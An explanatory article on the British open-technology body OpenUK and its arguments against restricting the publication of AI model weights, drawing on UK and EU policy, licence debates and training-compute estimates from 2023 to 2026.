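# OpenUK and restrictions on releasing AI model weights

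## OpenUK and what it means by open AI

OpenUK is a British not-for-profit company that represents the open technology sector, which publishes software, hardware, data and, in recent years, AI models for others to use and build on. It responds to legislation, publishes research and runs conferences. Since 2023 it has argued that AI should be open, while governments have been considering whether to let developers publish the most capable models.

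That dispute is about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it, and once a developer has put them on the internet, nobody can reliably withdraw them. Some researchers and officials therefore want rules that would ban or delay publishing weights, or set conditions on it. OpenUK argues that heavy regulation would leave AI to a few large companies, and that Britain's technological independence depends on openly available models. Most of its writing is about regulation in general, though, and only a little of it addresses bans on publishing weights.

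### Remit, leadership and funding

OpenUK told a House of Lords inquiry in 2023 that it focuses on the people in Britain who work in open source and the British companies that create and use it (*written evidence (LLM0115)*). Many of those people work from home for global companies, including the big technology firms. OpenUK represented software developers before it took up AI. In 2023 its standard description of itself listed software, hardware and data. By July 2026 it also listed open standards and "AI Openness", according to Lwin's (2026) press release, *AI Openness Report*. A sister body, OpenHQ, now handles international policy work.

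OpenUK's chief executive, Amanda Brock, is a lawyer. She told Bressers (2026), in *Sovereignty, policy, and OpenUK with Amanda Brock*, that she had been at OpenUK for almost seven years. Before that, she built the legal team at Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, which she joined in 2008. Her OECD profile, *Amanda Brock*, says she has also edited a book on open source law and policy. She describes OpenUK as a new model of industry body that gathers the people around open source and then tries to give them a voice in policy, with a group of lawyers who respond to proposed legislation.

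OpenUK takes sponsorship, grants and donations from companies, philanthropic organisations and the public sector, and its general sponsors supply its base funding each year. *AI Openness: 3 Years on From Llama 2* (2026) thanks Arm, GitHub, Google, Linaro, Microsoft and Red Hat as general sponsors. OpenUK's *State of Open* (2024) listed the same companies plus SUSE. Google is a leading AI developer that does not release the weights of its most capable models, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, is a major investor in OpenAI. OpenUK's AI advisory board in 2024 included employees of Microsoft and Arm, and a former policy lead from Stability AI, a British company known for releasing its models.

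*State of Open* (2023) says that OpenUK is "not a pay to play organisation". Its sponsors' interests are mixed in any case, so OpenUK's position would be hard to predict from its sponsor list. Google and Microsoft sell access to closed models, which a restriction on open competitors might protect, but both also depend on open source software and publish some open-weight models.

### Model weights and the rules that could restrict them

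A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple units joined by connections. OpenUK's glossary defines weights as the numerical values that control those connections. During training, a developer repeatedly feeds the network text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The result is a file of numbers that a comparatively short program can run. The file costs almost nothing to copy, even though training can be very expensive.

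The customer of a hosted model never receives that file. They send a request to the company's servers and get an answer back. The company sees the request, sets the price, and can alter or withdraw the model, whereas nobody can switch off a model already on a user's own machines. On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export control directive to restrict two of the AI company Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to US citizens, and Anthropic cut off access to both worldwide. According to OpenUK, the government let a select group of US companies use the models again on 24 June and lifted the rest of the ban on 30 June, except for China.

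Someone who holds the weights can run the model locally, so no data leaves the building. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) and share the altered version. By December 2024 developers had publicly shared more than 80,000 fine-tuned variants of Meta's Llama models, and by July 2026 there were over 200,000 derivatives of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers can study the model's internals directly, and users can train away the developer's safeguards. Without the training data and code, however, a holder cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check what it learned from, and the largest models need hardware that few people own.

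How much this matters depends on how good open-weight models are. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for these models, cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap has since narrowed, so a rule about publishing weights would now affect models near the frontier. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked fourth for intelligence, close behind the leading American systems.

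Such a rule could take several forms:

- A government licence would oblige a developer to obtain official permission before training or releasing a model (a software licence, by contrast, sets terms for users).
- A compute threshold attaches legal duties to any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation.
- Mandatory testing holds back a release until an evaluator has examined the model.
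- An export control forbids supplying a model to particular countries or people, which in practice rules out an unrestricted public download.
- An outright ban forbids publishing weights, either for all models or for a class of them.

These vary considerably in severity, and governments have mostly kept to the milder ones. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers may share frontier models with the government for security testing up to 30 days before release. The first draft of a European code of practice went further and would have required certain developers to have their models independently tested before release. Ben Brooks, a Harvard fellow who sits on OpenUK's AI advisory board, warned in OpenUK's 2024 report that this requirement could become a major bottleneck for open models. By July 2026 OpenUK was reporting rumours of a complete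 American ban on open models. It noted that most people thought a ban too extreme to happen, and judged informal pressure against Chinese models more likely.

### Open source, open innovation and closed models

OpenUK treats openness as a matter of degree. In its evidence to the Lords, it wrote of "shades of open" and complained that open source developers and regulators were misunderstanding each other. Developers divide software into open source and proprietary, while regulators tend to divide it into open and closed. If anyone can download a model, but only on restrictive terms, a regulator would call it open and a developer would call it proprietary. OpenUK calls such releases "open innovation".

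The test for open source comes from the Open Source Definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that approves software licences. Its fifth and sixth criteria forbid a licence to discriminate against any person, group or field of use. Brock put the test more bluntly at an OpenUK conference: "Anyone can use it for any purpose, and you enable your competitors." According to The Stack's article *UK.gov wants an almost open license for public AI projects*, she was responding to a plan for a licence that would stop companies from taking AI tools built by the British government and selling them back to it, as had already happened with a tool called Red Box. Brock said that OpenUK could support the effort, but that no project with such limits could count as open source.

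| Grade | Who may use the model | Can outsiders download the weights? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Anyone, for any purpose | Yes | Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates |
| Open innovation | Anyone who stays within the owner's restrictions | Yes | Llama 2, from Meta |
| Closed | Users of the owner's service, on its terms | No | GPT-4, from OpenAI |

OpenUK wants regulators to treat these grades differently, and compares a single rule for everything labelled "open source" to one law for lorries, cars and bicycles. The comparison is fair for commercial questions, because licence terms decide who can compete with whom. It works less well for release restrictions. A rule about publishing weights would apply to both Falcon and Llama 2, although they fall on opposite sides of OpenUK's line. Members of the public could download and alter either model, and licence terms are unlikely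 to deter a malicious user.

### The Llama 2 partnership

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. It had released the first Llama earlier that year under a research-only licence, and the model leaked within about a week. Outside developers improved on it so quickly that a Google employee warned, in a memo that also leaked, that Google had "no moat". Llama 2 let developers do that kind of work legally.

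Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* allowed people to use, modify and redistribute the model for free, subject to conditions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. Nobody could use the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. An acceptable use policy also prohibited use in certain fields, including military work and operating critical infrastructure. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* later kept the user limit but removed the ban on improving other models.

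OpenUK's launch-day statement (2023) described the user limit as a cap that a growing company might one day hit. Brock calculated that it would affect only services reaching more than 13.5 percent of the world's internet users. The limit's wording is narrower than OpenUK's description because it counts users in the month before the model's release, so a start-up that passed 700 million later would not have triggered it. The limit affected only companies that were already very large in July 2023, namely Meta's largest rivals.

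OpenUK partnered with Meta on the launch, and told the Lords it was the only "open source" organisation to do so. In 2026 it still described itself as the only open technology organisation to have supported the release. The OSI welcomed the wider access in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, but objected that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions", and said it had asked Meta for a correction.

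OpenUK says its remit is wider than open source, so its board was free to back Llama 2 even though the release did not meet the open source definition. The board did so unanimously. Brock called the decision a "no-brainer". She argued that large language models cost so much to train that open developers had never had a legitimate one of this kind to build on, and that the licence, whatever its faults, gave them certainty about what they could do. She did not claim that Llama 2 was open source, and the launch statement says nobody should officially describe it that way.

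The partnership matters for reading OpenUK's advocacy because Meta was publishing its weights and had a direct commercial interest in keeping such releases legal. OpenUK warns that regulation could hand AI to a few large companies, but it had lent its name to a product of one of them. OpenUK itself cautioned in its Lords evidence that a company which releases a model with commercial restrictions "may have long term control of a commercial ecosystem", a description that fits Meta well.

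Some evidence also suggests that OpenUK is independent. It disclosed the partnership to the Lords, and neither its 2024 nor its 2026 list of general sponsors includes Meta. Brock has since said, in ITPro's *Meta faces new 'open washing' accusations with AI whitepaper*, that the Llama models do not qualify as open source. ("Open washing" means passing off a restricted product as open.) OpenUK was more generous in 2023, when it assured the Lords that Meta's website did not claim Llama 2 was open source. It left out that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, had called the model open source on Facebook on launch day, which OpenUK's later reports record. These facts don't discredit OpenUK's arguments, but they are a reason to check whether a model on Llama 2's terms would deliver each benefit OpenUK attributes to openness.

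### From "open source AI" to "AI openness"

The Open Source Initiative (2024) released its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024 to try to settle what open source means for AI. A qualifying system must leave people free to use, study, modify and share it. Its developer must release the weights and the training code, plus enough information about the training data for someone to build a substantially similar system. The data itself can stay private in some cases.

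Few people were satisfied with the Open Source AI Definition. Meta, whose models don't meet it, rejected it immediately, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). Software freedom campaigners criticized it from the opposite side. Kühn (2024) wrote in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* that the moment they had feared for decades had arrived. Many critics thought its data requirements were too weak.

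Brock objected to defining open source AI at all. She told Gall (2024), in *The Open Source AI Definition*, that it was a mistake to define a market that will keep shifting, and pointed out that nobody had needed a definition of "open source cloud" or "open source mobile". She said that software and data are different kinds of intellectual property, and that if anything had to be defined, it should be the separate components. She stressed that these were her own views, not OpenUK's. The OSI's chair, Tracy Hinds, replied that an AI system is neither software nor data but a separate kind of thing, so the old definition could not simply be extended to cover it.

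Uptake has been low, which supports Brock at least on the practical point. OpenUK reported that by July 2026, 25 organisations and 170 individuals had endorsed the definition and five models had passed the OSI's validation. DeepSeek's R1 does not meet the definition, even though its weights carry a standard open source licence. In January 2025, a group that Crimlis (2025) names as the Open Source Alliance published a looser Open Weights Definition, which guarantees only the freedoms to use and to share. OpenUK now leans towards measuring openness by degree. One such measure is an index from Radboud University in the Netherlands that rates 14 components of a model as open, partly open or closed.

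OpenUK had already begun to avoid the argument over terminology. Shortly before the Llama 2 launch, it changed the title of its July 2023 report from "Open Source AI" to "AI Openness". Its *AI Openness Update Report* (2025) described a wider shift towards that phrase and towards "public good" AI. In 2026, OpenUK explained that "AI openness" covers a broad group of releases "without the distraction of debate on the meaning".

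But the debate has legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act partly exempts "free and open-source" models from its duties, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The definition of those words therefore affects which developers qualify. Brooks argued in OpenUK's 2024 report that regulators may need a less demanding definition than the OSI's if they want to encourage open releases. A broad term also makes it easy to credit every open model with benefits that only the most open ones provide. OpenUK told the Lords that one benefit of open source is an understanding of the data behind a model, provided the developer opens the data too, but most developers of open-weight models do not open their data.

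## OpenUK's case that restrictions favour large companies and harm Britain

OpenUK made its argument about competition to the House of Lords in November 2023, and its fullest argument about Britain's dependence on foreign models in its July 2026 report on AI openness.

### The competition argument

OpenUK's argument starts with the cost of training. It told the Lords that large language models had been "prohibitively expensive in terms of resource, compute and finances", which confined them to companies in the US and China. It gave no figure then, but in 2026 it put the cost of a leading model in early 2025 at about $100 million, and repeated the Chinese company DeepSeek's claim to have built R1 for a fifth of that. Sarvam, an Indian company with state-funded computing, trained two models from scratch on a budget of $50 million. Training costs have fallen, but most firms still could not afford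 them.

A firm that downloads published weights avoids the cost of training a model and pays only to adapt and run it. OpenUK's example was the leak of the first Llama model and the "no moat" memo that followed, whose author thought Google would struggle to sell AI when open developers were giving away close equivalents. OpenUK conceded that the memo was "simply the opinion of one employee", but its 2026 account omits this caveat. The caveat matters because the memo's forecast has not come true so far. Google and OpenAI still charge for closed models, and OpenUK itself calls the valuations of the American AI companies unprecedented.

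OpenUK warned that overly complex and prescriptive laws would create "regulatory capture leaving only a few companies able to comply" and to accept the liability that comes with supplying AI products. It did not explain how, but lawyers, testing and paperwork cost much the same whether a company has a hundred customers or a hundred million. A large company can spread the expense, while a developer that gives its model away has no sales to recover it from. Liability is a particular problem for open developers because almost all open source licences disclaim it as far as the law allows. "Regulatory capture" usually means that an industry has won over its regulator, but in OpenUK's sense a well-meant rule could cause it without any lobbying.

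The few companies left would then control access. OpenUK said that everyone else would have to pay for critical technology that they "may not inspect or modify", and that the owners could shut others out.

This argument fits some release restrictions better than others. The point about compliance costs applies to a government licence or mandatory testing, but hardly to an outright ban, which a developer can obey at no cost by keeping the weights private. A ban would harm smaller firms by removing the free models they build on. A compute threshold might exempt small developers but still deprive them of larger models they would otherwise have downloaded. OpenUK did not distinguish between these cases in 2023.

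OpenUK's warning about complexity has some support from events in the EU. OpenUK had advised the Lords to learn from the EU that "being first mover is not always best". In May 2026, after criticism that the AI Act was holding back innovation, the EU's Council and Parliament agreed to postpone the Act's most demanding duties. However, those duties concern high-risk uses of AI, not the release of models.

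### Where the large companies stand

Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives some evidence on whether the incumbent labs want restrictions, as one might expect if restrictions favour them. It appeared on 24 July, while the US government was considering how to respond to Chinese open-weight models. Its 25 signatories included Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Fortune (2026) described Nvidia and Microsoft as the letter's joint leaders, while the software developer Simon Willison credited Microsoft with shepherding it. The signatories argued, much as OpenUK had, that closed models leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", and asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also admitted that developers lose control of weights once they release them.

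The three leading closed labs, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did not sign *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on its first day. Microsoft, which did sign, sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, so James (2026) overstated the point in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* by reporting that no signatory sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's version of the letter carried more than 270 names, including four of OpenUK's six general sponsors (GitHub, Google, Microsoft and Red Hat). Microsoft has since closed the list, which includes neither Anthropic nor OpenUK.

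These signatures count against the idea that the incumbents are jointly campaigning for restrictions. Even Anthropic, the most sceptical of the large labs about open release, replied that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). But it did call for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, where one model is trained on the outputs of another. OpenUK says DeepSeek used distillation to build R1, so a crackdown could slow some open-weight competitors even without a rule restricting the publication of weights.

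Signing takes little commitment, though, and OpenUK's claim is about the effects of rules, regardless of who asked for them. Axios suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its position. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they hold, so free alternatives threaten their margins. Nvidia sells chips and gains from every additional model that needs them. But Axios also thought restrictions could backfire on the labs by raising the cost of AI and limiting how many people adopt it.

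Some of the largest companies in the world led the letter, which also makes it harder to present the dispute as large companies against small ones. Customers who download an open model still need machines to run it on, and Nvidia and Microsoft supply them. Open weights give small firms more choice of model, but they probably shift some market power from companies that sell models to companies that sell computing.

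### The economic evidence

The strongest evidence for the competition argument is on price. OpenUK cites an OECD finding that open-weight models, on release, offer about 90 percent of the performance of comparable closed models at around a fifth of the price. In July 2026 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the performance gap at only 3.3 percent. It also reported that Chinese open models handle about 45 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many different models. OpenRouter's users are not typical of all customers, but the figures suggest that many buyers are using a cheaper alternative to closed models. A restriction that removed this alternative would make it easier for the closed labs to raise prices.

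The most specific estimate for Britain comes from Public First's *Capability, control and growth achieving sovereignty through open-source ai*, which Meta commissioned. The consultancy polled 541 senior decision-makers in British businesses in late 2025 and built its own economic models. It concluded that faster and wider adoption of open-source AI could add £40 billion to British growth by 2035. It didn't model a release restriction, so £40 billion is not an estimate of what one would cost. The respondents' main difficulty was a lack of suitable products, and more than three-quarters said they would adopt an open-source tool made for their industry if one existed.

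Compliance costs are much less well documented, and OpenUK gave the Lords no estimate of them. Public First comes closest. It calculated that if clearer data protection rules made businesses 10 percent more confident about using data for open-source AI, the gain could reach £250 million a year by 2035, but this figure concerns uncertainty about one existing law. The claim that only a few companies could afford to comply with AI regulation therefore rests on plausible reasoning about fixed costs, and nobody has yet shown how large those costs would be under a particular release rule.

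### Britain's reliance on foreign weights

In 2023 OpenUK told the Lords that open AI would be critical to the technological future of every country except the US and possibly China. Its 2026 report applies this to Britain, which it ranks third in the world for AI, far behind both. Google has owned DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI laboratory, since 2014. The government has announced investment in a British frontier model from a consortium called Lumen, but a founding member of Cosine, the company backing it, has indicated that the model will not be open source. A British firm that wants to run and alter a highly capable model therefore has to start from foreign weights.

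Locai Labs, a London company founded in 2025, takes an open-weight model from China or from Nvidia's Nemotron family, trains it further on British material, and compresses it to run on the customer's own machines. It claims that storing each weight in only four bits lets it fit models with up to a trillion parameters on workstations, with performance within about 5 percent of the original. Its chief executive, James Drayson, told OpenUK that British companies cannot match American or Chinese ones at training models from scratch, because chips are scarce and there is a 50-gigawatt backlog of grid connections. He says organisations that use hosted models merely "rent capability", sending their data abroad with no guarantee that the service will continue.

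Locai used its access to the weights of Alibaba's Qwen to improve the model's Welsh. There were few if any Welsh conversations to train on, so the company generated artificial ones from translated subtitles. After this training, the model's scores in mathematics, science and safety fell by around half, because the new data differed so much from what it had learned before. Locai's remedy is to have the model generate data that reflects its earlier training, and to mix this with the Welsh data so that the training covers its old skills too. A customer of a hosted service could attempt this work only if the owner allowed it, and would not own the result. The fall in safety scores also suggests that a firm can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to.

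Open weights free Locai from only some suppliers. It trains some models of 30 to 250 billion parameters from scratch, on British-owned computers, for national security customers who need to trace all the training data. But its workstations use Nvidia chips, and OpenUK accepts that openness cannot reduce dependence on the few companies that supply advanced processors. Locai also may not be typical. Tom Wilkinson, the Scottish government's chief data officer, told OpenUK that the main general-purpose AI tool in Scotland's public sector is Microsoft Copilot, and doubted that anyone there was yet actively choosing between more and less open AI for working systems.

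### The export controls of June 2026

OpenUK's main evidence that dependence is dangerous is the American order of 12 June that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the flaw was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in American use of export controls on frontier models.

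OpenUK concluded that a foreign-controlled service can change, become more expensive or disappear with little notice. It interviewed Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who maintains widely used open source software and had lost access to Fable. Without it, he could no longer scan his projects for security flaws and had to wait for other people to report them. He moved to DeepSeek, which he could run himself, although getting it to work was expensive. He agreed that in the long run he was swapping an American dependency for a Chinese one.

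According to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026), the House of Commons science committee warned in July that British researchers could lose key technologies in AI, space and quantum computing. It urged ministers to explain how the country would become less dependent on foreign suppliers. The committee's warning supports OpenUK's diagnosis and came from outside the open source industry.

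However, Fable and Mythos were closed models that Anthropic hosted, so the episode bears only indirectly on release restrictions. It shows the advantage of holding a copy of the weights, since a model already on a British computer would have kept working throughout June. But no rule about publishing weights was involved, so the episode isn't evidence that such a rule had harmed anyone. British policy could not have prevented the order, although it could have left users better prepared with alternatives.

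### What the GitHub figures measure

OpenUK also uses data from GitHub, where many open source developers keep their code, to show what Britain has at stake. It and the investment firm Runa Capital counted AI repositories (project folders) with more than 1,000 stars from users, and assigned each to a country by its owner's location. In July 2026 the US had 1,131, China 685 and the UK 161, ahead of Germany with 125. That is a respectable number for Britain, which has about a fifth of America's population and a seventh as many of these repositories.

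The count is rough because it leaves out owners who give no location, and because Chinese developers use GitHub less. Elsewhere, the report gives the UK 184 repositories, up from 83 in 2023, without explaining the difference. OpenUK cautions that stars measure attention, not use or quality.

These figures also can't measure the effect of a release restriction. Developers mostly share models on Hugging Face, which holds no location data, so the GitHub count mainly covers the software around models. Britain's best-known entries, OpenClaw and AutoGPT, are agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Some of this software also works with closed models. For example, Agentmemory, a popular British project, gives a lasting memory to coding tools including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OpenUK has no comparison of similar countries, or of the same country at different times,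 with and without a restriction, which a proper test would need.

### Whom a British rule would affect

The same data led OpenUK to a conclusion that weakens its case against a purely British rule. Its researchers found that companies develop most large models privately and publish them complete, while developer communities build agents and tools together. Brock wrote in the 2026 report that Britain "is not well served by throwing money at building new large models" and should concentrate on agents, developer tools and customisation. If Britain follows this advice, few British companies will have frontier weights to publish, so a rule against publishing them would directly affect very few.

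Restrictions could still affect some British developers. Locai releases its adapted models under an open source licence, and Madhavapeddy's team at Cambridge publishes the weights of Tessera, a model that maps the Earth's surface from satellite data. A ban on publishing any weights would cover both, but a compute threshold set near the frontier would probably exclude Tessera and might exclude Locai's models, depending on whether regulators counted the computing used to train the original model.

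British firms would suffer much more if the law also limited the use of foreign weights. Britain cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China, but it could forbid British firms from downloading it. Locai would lose much of the material it works with. Foreign developers might also keep their models out of Britain to avoid liability there. OpenUK's argument about dependence is persuasive against such rules, which go well beyond restricting what British developers release.

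Foreign suppliers may stop publishing weights anyway. Alibaba has kept its Qwen 3.7 models on its own servers, although earlier versions remain open, and by July 2026 Meta's new AI division had released only closed models. Anastasia Stasenko, who runs the AI company Pleias, wrote in OpenUK's report that a community built on corporate releases depends on a "revocable gift". Copies already downloaded keep working but become outdated. Madhavapeddy proposes that countries have their own models, built on open training data. That is hard to reconcile with Brock's advice against funding large British models. His advice makes sense only while foreign companies keep publishing weights good enough to build on.

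## British proposals and OpenUK's responses, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, British ministers and parliamentary committees moved from broad principles for AI towards legal powers over the companies that develop the most capable models. OpenUK gave detailed advice at the start of this period, when the government was still promising not to legislate.

### The White Paper and OpenUK's advice

In March 2023 the Conservative government published a White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed that existing regulators, such as those for data protection and competition, apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. It proposed no new AI law, and developers would not need permission to publish weights.

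OpenUK brought engineers, data scientists and lawyers to a government round table on the White Paper in July 2023. That autumn it gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, which asked whether large language models needed specific rules. OpenUK recommended a "light touch principles based approach", which was close to what the government already planned. It argued that most of the necessary law already existed and concerned how people use technology. For example, a bank that used a language model would still answer to financial regulators. OpenUK accepted that some AI-specific regulation might be needed, but thought a code of conduct could probably provide it. It wanted any rules to be easy to revise, because it believed that lawmakers had regulated the early internet without being able to foresee how it would develop, and had then struggled to replace those rules.

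OpenUK also suggested that a developer's benefits and liability should vary with how open its release was. This makes sense as competition policy, but a regulator worried about misuse might do the opposite and place the heaviest duties on developers whose models anyone can alter. OpenUK told the Lords that the risks of opening language models were "largely the same as for closed systems", and its advice here depends heavily on that claim.

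OpenUK's most urgent complaint in 2023 was about copyright. It understood that nobody was training large language models in Britain, because developers could not tell whether the law let them use publicly available data. It asked the government to confirm that they could, and suggested supporting the creative industries through bulk payments or taxes instead of royalties. In July 2026 OpenUK reported that the question remained unresolved and that the government was consulting again. For a British company hoping to train and publish a model, this uncertainty was a more immediate legal obstacle than any release restriction.

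OpenUK also objected to how the government was consulting. It said that officials had spoken to a few companies that sell open source products but not to the bodies that represent open source developers, and that this would probably lead to "bad law".

### What the Lords concluded

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee shared OpenUK's concern about competition. In its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, it recommended making market competition an explicit objective of AI policy. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, the committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing" and feared that a few firms could quickly take control of a critical market.

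However, the committee was mainly worried about lobbying. It saw open and closed developers as rivals who each wanted favourable rules, and it asked for stronger governance and transparency inside the science department and the AI Safety Institute (now AISI). These measures protect officials from undue influence, and they also apply to companies that lobby for openness, including Meta. They do little about OpenUK's separate concern that even a well-meant rule might cost too much for small firms to follow.

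The committee was more cautious than OpenUK about open models. Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI House of Lords report* lists its advice to treat the arguments on both sides "with care". The committee thought banning openly available models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. But it saw their spread as a credible security risk and wanted the institute to find ways of tracking models after release. It also called for mandatory safety tests on high-risk, high-impact models, because it considered voluntary commitments from a few firms inadequate.

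That last recommendation went well beyond a code of conduct. Nobody can reliably withdraw published weights, so testing an open-weight model can prevent harm only if it happens before publication. The requirement would therefore become a restriction on releasing weights.

The government kept to its plan not to legislate, but conceded that the most capable models might eventually need binding rules. When the Lords debated the report later in 2024, a speaker was still asking ministers for their current thinking on open and closed models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*.

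### Inspect and the promised AI bill

In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, the software it uses to test models, under an open source licence. A tester supplies a set of tasks, usually with the correct answers or a marking guide. Inspect puts each task to the model, if necessary over several steps and with access to tools such as a web browser. It then scores the responses by comparing them with the answers or by having a second model mark them. Because the code is public, outsiders can check how Inspect produced a score and run the same test on another model.

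OpenUK praised the release of Inspect, which fits its wider argument. If regulators ever require testing, small developers will not have to buy or write the basic software, so one of the fixed costs of compliance will be lower. Running thousands of tests on a large model will still take a lot of computing power, and designing a good test of, say, biological knowledge will take specialists.

Labour won the general election that July. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, it promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers never introduced such a bill. OpenUK therefore got roughly the outcome it had asked for in 2023, though its advice may not have been the cause.

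Labour's promise was also narrower than the heavy regulation OpenUK had warned about, because it covered only a handful of companies, nearly all of them foreign.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

In January 2025 the government turned to promoting AI with its AI Opportunities Action Plan, in which the technology investor Matt Clifford made 50 recommendations on computing, data, skills and other areas. OpenUK complained that the plan left out open source. The plan did suggest that public bodies share open source tools with each other, but none of its recommendations was devoted to open models.

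The government later gave open source more attention. In June 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced funding to give open source AI developers access to computing (Saran, 2026, *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*). The funding directly addresses OpenUK's point in 2023 about the cost of computing.

In July 2026 OpenUK also called for a British foundation that would hold open technologies, manage their governance and build up the necessary skills, much as the Linux Foundation does in the US and the Open Atom Foundation does in China. It complained that Britain keeps handing its inventions to other countries to manage and profit from. One of its examples was MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, which OpenUK describes as British in origin but which now belongs to an American foundation. The proposal would need public money and organisation,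 but hardly any regulation.

### Licences, compute thresholds and the EU's rules

A government licence would fairly clearly conflict with OpenUK's general advice. OpenUK wants the law to concentrate on uses of the technology, but a licence would regulate it before anyone had used it. A licence would also add to the compliance costs that OpenUK fears.

OpenUK's advice gives reasons both for and against compute thresholds. A high threshold spares small developers and universities much of the compliance cost that OpenUK worries about. But it is also a fixed number in a fast-moving field, the kind of prescriptive rule OpenUK expects to become outdated, and it doesn't account for how open a model is.

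The EU already has such a threshold. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (individual steps of arithmetic). The usual estimate of training computation is:

computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, a weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the developer's software works out how to adjust the weights. The largest version of Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens:

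6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23

This is about a twelfth of the EU's threshold. The same calculation gives very different results for two later open-weight models.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | One-twelfth |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Nearly four times |
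| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | One-third |

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small part of the network to process each token. This reduces computation enough to keep V3 below the threshold, even though it performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B or better on many tests. This supports OpenUK's doubts about prescriptive rules, since a threshold based on computation can miss a capable, efficiently trained model. The Act partly allows for this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

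Below the threshold, the EU's rules resemble OpenUK's advice that duties should vary with openness. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless they publish the weights under a free and open source licence. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, licences that limit use by the number of users do not qualify. A new model on Llama 2's terms would therefore not be exempt, while one on Falcon's terms would.

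Whatever the licence, the developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't forbid publishing the weights of such a model. Under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, developers need to guard the weights only until they publish them. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or recall a model, but a recall would not reach copies already downloaded.

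A firm that modifies someone else's model usually takes on none of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Llama 2 70B, a third is 2.8 × 10^23 operations, enough to train the model on about 670 billion more tokens. A company that adapted the model with a billion tokens of its own data would use about one two-thousandth of the original computation. Even if a firm exceeded the limit, its duties would cover only the modification.

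These rules apply to British companies that offer models in the EU. They burden small firms less than OpenUK's warnings about prescriptive regulation might suggest, because most customisation falls far below the limit. The heavier duties apply to companies that can pay for more than 10^25 operations of training. But small firms could still suffer if those companies chose not to publish their largest models in Europe to avoid those duties.

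### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

By autumn 2026 the British government no longer assumed that existing law was enough. A spokesperson quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) said the present framework might not "always be sufficient as AI capabilities develop". In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to a parliamentary committee that the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration. In October Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

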